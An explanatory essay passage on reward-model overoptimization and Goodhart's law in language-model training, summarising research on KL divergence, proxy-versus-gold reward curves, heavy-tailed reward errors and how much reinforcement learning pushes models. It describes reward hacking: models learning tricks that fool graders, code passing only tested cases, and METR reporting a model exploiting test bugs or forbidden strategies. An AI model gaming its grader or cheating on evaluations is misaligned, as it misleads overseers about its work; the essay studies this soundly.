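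AI researchers are better placed, since they can keep a copy of a model and calculate the probabilities it gave to each answer. They still have to choose which copy to compare against. Suppose two rounds of training each raise a model's scores by one standard deviation. Each round measures 0.5 nats against the model just before it. Measured from the start, the total is 2 nats rather than 1, because the measure grows with the square of the total shift. A developer who reports only the latest round will make the pressure look smaller.

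The original model may also be the wrong standard if human behaviour is what matters. Cohen and colleagues point out that a model can stay close to an imitation of people and still be very far from the people themselves. For example, people might never give a certain answer, while a model trained to imitate them gives it once in 1,000 times because its training examples didn't rule it out. A second model that behaves exactly like the imitator has moved 0 nats from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite. The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would look like those in the silent-teacher experiment. If they are right, the version with a limit of 10 nats was more than 10 nats away from real conversations.

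### One decision or many

A figure in nats also means little until you know how many decisions it covers. If decisions are independent, their nats add up. Thirty pupils who each move 0.131 nats per lesson together move 3.9 nats per lesson, or about 785 over 200 lessons. A chatbot that gives the best of 16 answers moves 1.84 nats per question, or about 1,840 over 1,000 questions. The class's total is more than 400 times the chatbot's figure for one question, but less than half its total for 1,000.

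People's decisions are often not independent. If either all the pupils ask a question or none does, the whole class moves only 0.131 nats per lesson. Once you have watched one pupil, watching the other 29 adds no evidence. Multiplying one person's movement by the number of people would overstate the total wherever people copy each other or follow the same instructions.

Yudkowsky describes a similar ambiguity in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their work once, but the program had to find good moves in every game. Someone comparing a school with a chatbot has to decide whether to count the choice of a new teaching method once or count every lesson that uses it.

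### Bits that measure different things

Yudkowsky's bits, KL divergence and the information an optimizer receives are different quantities, even though each can be measured in bits or nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, but converting between the units doesn't convert one quantity into another.

Yudkowsky's measure and KL divergence sometimes agree. Suppose an answer either passes or fails, one ordinary answer in four passes, and you keep drawing until you get a pass. Both measures then give 2 bits, which for the KL divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. But if you rank answers more finely and keep the best of 16, Yudkowsky's measure averages 4.9 bits, while the KL divergence is only 2.6 bits.

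The information used to select a behaviour can be larger or smaller than the movement it produces. Learning which of two answers scored higher takes one bit of feedback, and choosing that answer moves the policy by 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. But suppose 1,000 teachers each choose independently between two equally popular reading schemes. An official then announces which scheme raises test scores, and every teacher adopts it. The announcement contains only one bit. Each teacher moves by one bit, so together they move by 1,000 bits, or 693 nats.

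*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that there is no upper limit to how much optimization one bit can unlock, provided the world is already set up for it. Here, somebody had already written both schemes, and the teachers were ready to follow the announcement. If they had ignored it, they would have received the same bit, but their behaviour would have moved 0 nats.

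## What happens when a reward model is optimized too far

To find out when optimizing a proxy further starts to harm the goal, researchers must measure both at many levels of optimization. This is rarely possible with a school or a hospital. It is much easier with a chatbot, because researchers can restart from the same original model and optimize it by a different amount each time.

The proxy in these experiments is usually the score from a reward model. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair they prefer, and train the reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores.

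### A model in place of people

Asking people to judge answers at every level of pressure would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used the score from a large reward model as the goal, called the gold reward. This model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They recorded which answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs, and used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

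The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model for the proxy score, either by choosing the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning. At first the gold reward rose along with the proxy score. With enough optimization, the gold reward fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization.

One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" got the highest score from a small proxy. Among 100, the answer with the highest proxy score described a tornado full of sharp debris. It scored much higher than the sponge on the proxy, but its gold reward was much lower. Results for single questions don't always follow the average, though. Among 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score described a pothole, and its gold reward was slightly higher than the sponge's.

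The gold reward is only a stand-in for what people want. In real training, people's choices can also differ from what they want, because they sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. The proxies were also built the same way as the gold model, so they may have shared some of its mistakes. A reward model trained on human choices might therefore go wrong after less optimization than these proxies did.

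### The rise and the fall

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward followed a simple curve for each method. They measured movement by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and set the original model's average gold reward to zero. The curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Roughly, α describes how much optimization raises the gold reward, and β how strongly overoptimization reduces that gain. Both have to be estimated from data, and they differ between methods and reward models. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to zero, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

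The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. The formula then accurately predicted the results for 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence than a close fit to data they already had, because they could not have adjusted the formula to match results they had not seen.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far. Since KL divergence is d², reaching that point takes four times as many nats as reaching the peak.

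For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.72) times the value of d at the peak. The KL divergence at that point is therefore e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

The formulas also give the gold reward at other points, as a share of its maximum:

| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
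|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | Far below the start | 0% |

Suppose the gold reward peaks when the chatbot gives the best of 19 answers, which is about 2 nats. It would then return to its starting value of zero at 8 nats, or the best of about 8,100 answers. The points where the curves return to zero are calculated from the fitted formulas, so they are less certain than the basic rise and fall.

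If the goal and the random noise in the proxy both follow bell curves, the noise only slows the rise in the goal (regressional failure) and can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly comes from extremal failure, as the chatbot starts to give answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model might keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length that anyone wants.

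### Why a proxy looks sound before the peak

Until the gold reward peaks, every increase in optimization pressure raises both the proxy score and the gold reward. Someone who stopped by then and checked the gold reward would correctly conclude that the proxy had worked so far, but they couldn't infer that twice as much pressure would also be safe.

A check made after the peak can show as much improvement as one made before it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward is at 75 per cent of its maximum both at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence and at 2.25 times it. An auditor who measures the goal once and finds a large improvement therefore can't tell whether more pressure would help or harm. Researchers audited many of the social metrics described earlier under only one set of incentives, so those audits have the same limitation.

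Checks at two levels of pressure are more informative. Suppose the gold reward is 0.80 at 1 nat (d = 1) and 1.05 at 2.25 nats (d = 1.5). Dividing the gold reward by d gives 0.80 and 0.70. Under the best-of-n formula, this ratio follows the straight line α − βd, so β must be 0.2 and α must be 1. The peak should then come at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats.

Such a forecast is fragile. If the second check had given 1.11 instead of 1.05, the same calculation would have put the peak at nearly 15 nats. The forecast also depends on the formula, and nobody has shown that it holds for schools or hospitals.

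### Larger models and different methods

Reward models were more resistant to overoptimization when they were larger or were trained on more comparisons. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance at predicting which answer the gold model preferred. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially.

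The size of the chatbot mattered less. A version with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the version with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. But both versions reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy score and gold reward. This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger model might overoptimize faster.

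Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of chatbot, and they thought neither could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They warned that their formulas might fail for systems that could, so it would be risky to conclude that capability doesn't matter.

Reinforcement learning uses many more nats than best-of-n for a similar effect, but the two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between proxy and gold at first, and later reached a higher peak gold score. Even so, if one team uses best-of-n and another uses reinforcement learning, the rise in the proxy score is a better guide than nats to which team has optimized harder.

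### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model. They adjust the chatbot directly to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, and a setting controls how far it can move from the original. With no separate score to exploit, one might hope that overoptimization would disappear.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on models that summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

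Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. A curve with the best-of-n shape fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for a peak than for either formula.

Models can go wrong in this way because the training data cover only a tiny share of possible answers. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and two people compared the first two and disagreed about which was better. A chatbot that gives each of those two answers half the time fits the data as well as possible, but so does one that always gives the third answer, however bad it is, because nobody has judged it.

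The smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimized almost immediately, while those with 6.9 billion were much less prone to it. Chatbot size had only a weak effect in the earlier experiment, but the two results may be compatible. A chatbot trained by these methods also acts as the reward model, so a larger chatbot is in effect a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models held up better under optimization.

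Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimization, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

### How much pressure a proxy can take

If a better reward model can withstand more optimization pressure, a figure such as 8 nats means little unless we know how good the reward model is. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the useful amount of pressure depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

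They assume that the quality of answers follows a bell curve. A chatbot that moves K nats can then raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations, the ceiling derived in the previous section. The data impose a second ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nobody can learn anything from them about the rest. Even a chatbot that knew exactly which of the 2M was best could do no better than give that one, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve averages at most √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Only a share p of the answers will be relevant to any particular question, so the combined limit is

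gain ≤ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The gain therefore grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). Beyond about ln(pM) nats, where p is the share of answers that are relevant, more movement can't improve quality. If every answer were relevant, 600 comparisons would support at most about 7 nats of useful movement and 300,000 would support about 13, which is less than twice as much from 500 times the data. If only one answer in 100 were relevant, the figures would be about 2.6 and 8.7 nats. Nobody knows p for a real chatbot, so a developer can use the theorem to see how the limit grows, but not to calculate exactly where it is.

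To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they chose the best of up to 8,192 answers and found the highest gold reward it reached. For the smallest proxies, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, ln M explained almost as much (99.0 per cent), and √M explained only 80 per cent. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences, √(ln M) explained less of the variation, around 95 or 96 per cent.

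The returns to extra data clearly diminish fast, although the exact formula is less certain. The tests measured how high the gold reward rose, not how many nats that took, so they only indirectly support the advice about how far to optimize. The researchers also used no human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot. The theorem sets an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain why the gold reward falls.

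Overoptimization can depend on the model's size as well as the amount of data. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at levels of KL divergence where models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse. A KL limit that is safe for one model may be unsafe for a larger or smaller one.

Whether a social metric fails also depends on how hard people push it relative to how much pressure it can withstand. A crude metric may fail when people are offered a small bonus, while one that stays close to its goal can still work when they are threatened with dismissal.

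### Rare but enormous errors

Two proxies can be equally accurate on average and still respond very differently to optimization pressure. Much depends on how often they make extremely large errors.

Suppose half of all answers are good and worth 1, half are bad and worth 0, and an answer's score is its value plus a random error. A good answer scores 6 if its error is 5, and a bad one scores 6 if its error is 6. The odds that an answer scoring 6 is good therefore depend on how much rarer an error of 6 is than an error of 5. The table compares errors drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the density of an error x is proportional to x to the power −3.5.

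| Score | Odds that the answer is good: bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 6 | 245 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 20 | 290 million to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

If a reward model's errors follow a bell curve, a higher score is always better evidence of quality. If the errors are exponentially distributed, raising the score past a certain point adds no further evidence. If they follow a power law, a moderately high score provides good evidence but an extremely high one provides almost none, because it nearly always comes from a huge error that could have happened to any answer.

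*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. When errors are exponential, harder selection raises the goal until it levels off. When errors follow a power law, the goal rises, then falls back to the level it would have had without selection.

They also estimated how selective someone can safely be when large errors follow a power law. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can already be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, their formula implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until selection reaches roughly one candidate in 50 billion.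 A high correlation in ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize hard.

In all these cases the errors are independent of the goal, so selecting by score can't make the average outcome worse than not selecting. A better candidate is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. Selection does harm only if the largest errors favour bad options. For example, a fraudulent investment fund can report almost any return, while an honest one is limited to what it earned. Someone who picks the fund with the highest reported return would then do worse than someone who picks at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case of this kind in which harder selection makes the expected outcome worse without limit.

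They also simulated 100,000 algorithms that recommended content to a user. The test used to choose between them underestimated how much recommendations would change the user's tastes. Across all the algorithms, test results and actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8. Yet the algorithm that did best on the test gave the user a satisfaction score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm available. The researchers say this simple example isn't compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

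### Large errors and limits on movement

Many developers try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A chatbot can then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score while barely diverging from the original model and without giving better answers.

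Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates an ordinary answer by more than t is 1/t³. It then overrates one answer in a billion by more than 1,000, and those answers are overrated by 1,500 on average. A chatbot that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by about 15, but its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than 100,000 once in every 10,000 answers, its average score rises by the same amount with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. If scores followed a bell curve, raising the average by 15 standard deviations would require a divergence of more than 110 nats.

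If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, true quality keeps improving as the developer relaxes the penalty, without limit if the goal has no maximum.

Kwa and colleagues checked two publicly available reward models. The first model's scores looked light-tailed on answers written by a chatbot but were harder to classify on random strings of text. They tested the second model only on random strings, and its scores looked light-tailed too. They also searched for strings that the first model would score unusually highly, but the ones they found were so improbable that using them 1 per cent of the time would increase a chatbot's KL divergence from its original version by about 13 nats, with almost no gain in score.

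This makes the most extreme form of the problem look unlikely for those two models, but it doesn't make them safe to optimize without limit. The favourable result also requires independent errors, and the researchers think real reward models violate this condition. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted also suggest that the errors aren't independent. If they were, choosing the best of n answers couldn't push the gold reward below its starting point, yet the best-of-n curve eventually goes below it.

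### When there is no slack left

Overoptimization also occurs in systems much simpler than language models. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small artificial environments, such as a grid that an agent crosses one square at a time. They gave each environment a true reward and several proxies that differed from it to varying degrees, then optimized for each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended up below a level it had reached under weaker pressure.

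The other four-fifths had no such fall, so a fall is common in these environments but far from inevitable. The percentage depends on which environments and proxies the researchers included, and it isn't an estimate for real AI training.

The researchers explain this geometrically. Every possible policy is a point inside a shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction. Moving the policy towards a higher proxy reward usually raises the true reward too, until the policy reaches a side. The policy then has to slide along that side, and the route that raises the proxy fastest may lower the true reward. In the earlier example, the teacher's drilling similarly reduced learning only once she had no idle hours left.

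The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much they differ. When the angle is small, the true reward is less likely to fall. A fall becomes more likely as optimization pressure increases, because each new side the policy reaches leaves it fewer ways to raise the proxy. The proxy also improves more slowly once the easy gains are gone, so a slowdown may warn of a fall without anyone having to measure the true reward.

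Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to stop. If a developer is confident that the angle is at most 30 degrees, the rule is to stop when a step raises the proxy by less than half as much as an unobstructed step of the same size would. (One half is the sine of 30 degrees.) Up to that point, the true reward can't have fallen. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it also stopped many runs that would have continued to improve. On average, it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the developer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer applies.

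### Stopping early

Developers who can measure the goal directly can check it during training and stop when it no longer improves. The curves for language models suggest that developers don't have to stop exactly at the peak. Stopping at half the KL divergence where the gain peaks would lose 9 per cent of the maximum gain with best-of-n and 5 per cent with reinforcement learning. Stopping at twice that divergence would lose 17 and 8 per cent, and the serious losses come much later.

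But the checks have to start early enough. In the experiments on direct preference optimization, a developer who first checked at the end of the training data would often have missed the peak. Human checks are also slow and expensive, which is why developers use reward models. If a team tries hundreds of versions and keeps the one that does best on its audit, it also selects for the audit's errors.

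A KL penalty doesn't seem to remove the need for these checks. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't change the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on the details of their training setup.

### Collecting fresh feedback

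Instead of stopping, developers can ask people to compare the chatbot's latest answers and train a new reward model on those comparisons. The new model's training data then includes the kinds of answers that the old one scored too highly. This is similar to replacing an exam once teachers have learned to predict its questions.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. Suppose developers divide a total movement d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so together they give

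R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Splitting the same movement into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold reward from a single round. At the single-round peak, that reward is βd, so two rounds would raise it by 69 per cent and ten would more than triple it.

This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the values of d add up. Gao and colleagues note that it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the formula probably breaks down for very small movements. They also reason that fresh feedback doesn't reduce the part of the gap that comes from ordinary noise in the reward model.

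The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived may not apply here, because it assumes that someone chose all the pairs in advance. People who compare the chatbot's current answers can focus on the ones that matter, and might learn more from the same number of comparisons.

More rounds of feedback can't correct a mistake that the judges keep making. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Judges who couldn't tell real grasping from the appearance of it would have kept rewarding the same behavior.

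## How hard current AI training pushes its rewards

Gao and colleagues deliberately optimized small models until they did worse on the intended goal. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to much larger models, often to improve their maths and programming. In each training step, the model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a reward model or a program that checks an answer or runs some code. In either case, its score is the proxy. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

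### How much a score changes the model

The closest equivalent to stakes in AI training is how much a score changes the model's weights, since a model has no salary or job to lose. The size of that change depends on how the model's other attempts at the same problem scored. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard method that subtracts the average score of all the attempts at a problem from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's advantage, and a larger advantage produces a larger change in the weights.

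Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is 15/16. If 15 pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1/16, so the lone pass is reinforced 15 times as strongly. A trick that fools the grader therefore gets the most reinforcement on problems the model can rarely solve honestly, and very little on problems it nearly always solves.

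A KL penalty, which penalizes divergence from the original model, can counteract this. But Khatri and colleagues used no KL penalty, and they say this is in line with other reports on large-scale training. Developers who do use one can give it very little weight. In some experiments in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) multiplied the divergence by 0.001. If the original model passes a problem once in a million attempts, passing every time would require a divergence of at least ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If the penalty applied to the whole answer, it would be about 0.014, while the reward would rise by almost 1.

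Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is a stronger restraint. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares two ways of training a language model on new tasks: reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, and supervised training, in which the model imitates example answers. The model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the model less and did less damage to its performance on unrelated tests. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it mostly changes how often the model does things it already did sometimes.

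Shenfeld and colleagues also proved a version of this for pass-or-fail rewards. Among policies that always pass, reinforcement learning ends up at the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. The proof makes assumptions that neural networks don't fully satisfy, and the experiments used fairly small models.

A tendency to stay close to the original model can favour gaming the grader if the original model did that more often than it solved the problem honestly. Suppose it solves a problem honestly in 1 per cent of attempts, fools the grader in 3 per cent and fails in the rest. The closest policy that always passes keeps the same proportions, so it fools the grader three-quarters of the time. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln 25, or 3.2 nats, compared with 4.6 nats for the closest policy that always solves the problem honestly.

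### Many attempts, one set of weights

By default, Khatri and colleagues' model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts per training step. Shenfeld and colleagues used 64 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in each of 10,400 steps. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of cheaper ways to train models by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates the total at about 5.3 million attempts.

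With this many attempts, training will probably find even rare tricks. Suppose a model finds a trick once in 10,000 attempts. At 768 attempts a step, the chance that the trick appears is about 7 per cent in any one step and over 99.9 per cent in 100 steps.

In AI training, every attempt comes from the same weights, so reinforcing a trick once makes it more likely in all later attempts at that problem, and probably at similar ones. Between schools, a trick has to spread by copying. A single discovery may still have no lasting effect, because one attempt among hundreds changes the weights only slightly and updates from other problems can cancel that change. But if the trick keeps working, the increases in its use compound. If each training step raised the odds of using it by 5 per cent, it would go from one attempt in 10,000 to half of all attempts in about 190 steps.

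Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so 768 attempts probably explore less than 768 different programmers would. How developers divide the attempts among problems seems to matter little. When Khatri and colleagues kept the total number of attempts fixed and varied the number per problem from 8 to 32, scores improved along almost the same curve.

### How long the training lasts

Each step in AI training is one round of learning, although the feedback can arrive slightly late. In Khatri and colleagues' preferred set-up, the model could learn from attempts written by a version of itself up to eight steps older.

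The longest run in "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialized chip running for an hour). R1-Zero's reinforcement learning also took 100,000 GPU-hours, which the paper puts at 3.75 per cent of the computing used to pretrain R1-Zero. The two runs used different chips, so equal hours don't mean equal amounts of computing. The paper also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

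These figures describe what developers put in, and the effect on the model doesn't grow in proportion. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate on maths problems followed an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain = 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the computing used so far, C_mid is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one of their comparisons, B was about 2 for their preferred method. At that value, twice C_mid produces 80 per cent of the possible gain, four times produces 94 per cent and eight times produces 98 per cent. The last doubling uses as much computing as all the earlier training and adds only 4 percentage points. Someone who judged pressure by GPU-hours alone would think the model had changed much more in that period than its scores indicate.

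Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, and it closely predicted the pass rate in the second half. But the pass rate was a proxy, measured on problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, it kept rising after scores on other maths tests had stopped improving. This is a mild form of drift, and it could have happened without gaming if the model was learning things that helped only with that collection.

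Developers who notice a model using a trick to earn rewards can repair the grader or remove the task, so the model doesn't always get thousands of uninterrupted rounds to perfect it. The rewards for the trick then stop, but the habit remains in the weights unless further training weakens it or the developers go back to an earlier copy. To improve the results of training, Khatri and colleagues removed problems from later rounds once the model passed them at least 90 per cent of the time. This would also end the rewards for a trick that had made a problem easy, but by then the model would have learned the trick thoroughly and might use it elsewhere.

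It is hard to say how many rounds the strongest models go through. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1, so the starting point for the tenfold increase to o3 isn't public. The leading developers generally don't publish the number of reinforcement learning steps, the attempts per problem, the KL divergence from the pretrained model or how often they repair graders. Outsiders have to extrapolate from open models and academic experiments, most of them much smaller.

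### At most one bit per attempt

All these attempts tell the model surprisingly little. Thinking Machines explains why by splitting the update after each attempt into a direction and a number. The direction is the change in weights that would make that attempt more likely. Anyone with a copy of the model could calculate it without knowing what the grader rewards. Only the number, the attempt's advantage, depends on the grader. By the data-processing inequality, the update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage does:

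information per attempt ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ k,

where H measures how unpredictable the advantage is, in bits, and k is the number of values it can take. With a pass-or-fail score, the limit is one bit, even if the attempt is thousands of words long.

On this estimate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. One of Thinking Machines' own runs, with 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, supplied at most 320,000 bits. A model that imitates text gets roughly one bit from every token, so it can receive about 1,000 times as much information from a text of the same length. The limit applies to the kind of reinforcement learning that developers commonly use on language models, and other kinds could extract more from each attempt.

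The actual amount is often well below the limit, because each attempt gives the model little information when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all pass. The table shows how the amount depends on the pass rate, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Share of attempts that pass | Most information per attempt, in bits | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same score | Smallest movement needed to pass every time, in nats |
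|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 85% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 19% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | Almost zero | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 19% | 0.1 |

When all attempts at a problem get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the model never fools the grader, training can't reinforce gaming. But the model's behaviour has the most room to change on problems it passes only rarely. If it passes once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt provides very little information, yet training may eventually change its behaviour on that problem a great deal.

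### How so little information can change so much

In one experiment, Morris and colleagues trained a model with 7.6 billion parameters by adjusting only 13 numbers, which took up 26 bytes (208 bits) in total. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of those numbers across the whole model. The model's average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, compared with 55.2 per cent when training adjusted every parameter. Adjusting the 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from adjusting every parameter.

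The scores before training and after full training come from an earlier study, so differences in testing could explain part of the gain. The researchers also mention evidence that the pretraining data for this family of models may have included similar problems, in which case training may partly have helped the model use what it had already learned. Even so, it is striking that such a small change could have a large effect.

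The same 13 numbers were less useful for supervised training. On easier problems, the model got 91 per cent right after reinforcement learning and 83 per cent after imitating solutions. Morris and colleagues give its score before training as 76 per cent in one place and 88 in another, so it isn't clear how much either method helped. They suggest that a solution doesn't show which of its details matter, so a model imitating it has to store them all. A score, by contrast, helps separate what raises the reward from what doesn't.

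*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, gives a similar explanation. Pretraining supplies far more information than reinforcement learning, but most of it is irrelevant to the task that developers later reward. The few bits from reinforcement learning are all about that task, and they update a model that already contains most of the information it needs. A small change in a large model's weights can also change its policy substantially.

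Suppose a model has 1,000 habits that occasionally appear in its answers, and one of them, such as checking its arithmetic, greatly improves the pass rate. Identifying that habit takes only about 10 bits of information in principle. If training then raises the habit from 1 per cent of answers to 99 per cent, the model's behaviour shifts by 4.5 nats of KL divergence per answer.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcing correct attempts and ignoring wrong ones performed much like the standard method on science questions. This casts doubt on the post's claim that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which is nearly the same method, works less well than reinforcement learning because the useful information gets lost among irrelevant details. However, their version kept producing fresh attempts as the model changed, which may matter more than the kind of score.

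The post also assumes that the reward perfectly describes what the developers want. If it doesn't, the same few bits will direct the model just as precisely towards whatever the grader accepts. A model may already have the habits of checking arithmetic and of writing code that works only for the tester's examples, and reinforcement learning could strengthen either. It is much less likely to teach a trick that requires knowledge the model lacks. This limits gaming by weak models more than by strong ones, which can already do more of the things that might fool a grader.

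### What the grader leaves open

How much a model can game its reward depends partly on the task. If a maths problem has one correct answer, a program can check the model's answer against it. Khatri and colleagues graded maths this way and graded code by running tests on it. Both methods still leave some room for gaming, because a model can get about half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, and code can pass every test but fail on untested cases.

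Reward models seem to leave more room for gaming than rules do. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rules that rewarded correct answers and a specified format. The company avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were prone to gaming, usually called reward hacking in AI training, during large-scale reinforcement learning. This is useful evidence because DeepSeek had a reason to want a reward model to work, since one could have scored many more kinds of answer. But we can't tell from this statement how often the hacking happened or how much training it took.

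Rules can't grade everything people want from a chatbot. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes an earlier model, DeepSeek used a reward model for tasks without a definite answer, such as creative writing. The same model can therefore have little room to game its rewards in maths but much more in essays.

The capacity for gaming also depends on the model's skill. A grader that was good enough for one model may have flaws that only a more capable model can find. This capacity can therefore grow between generations of models, or even during training, even if the task stays the same.

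In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its standard test set-up, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids.

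| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

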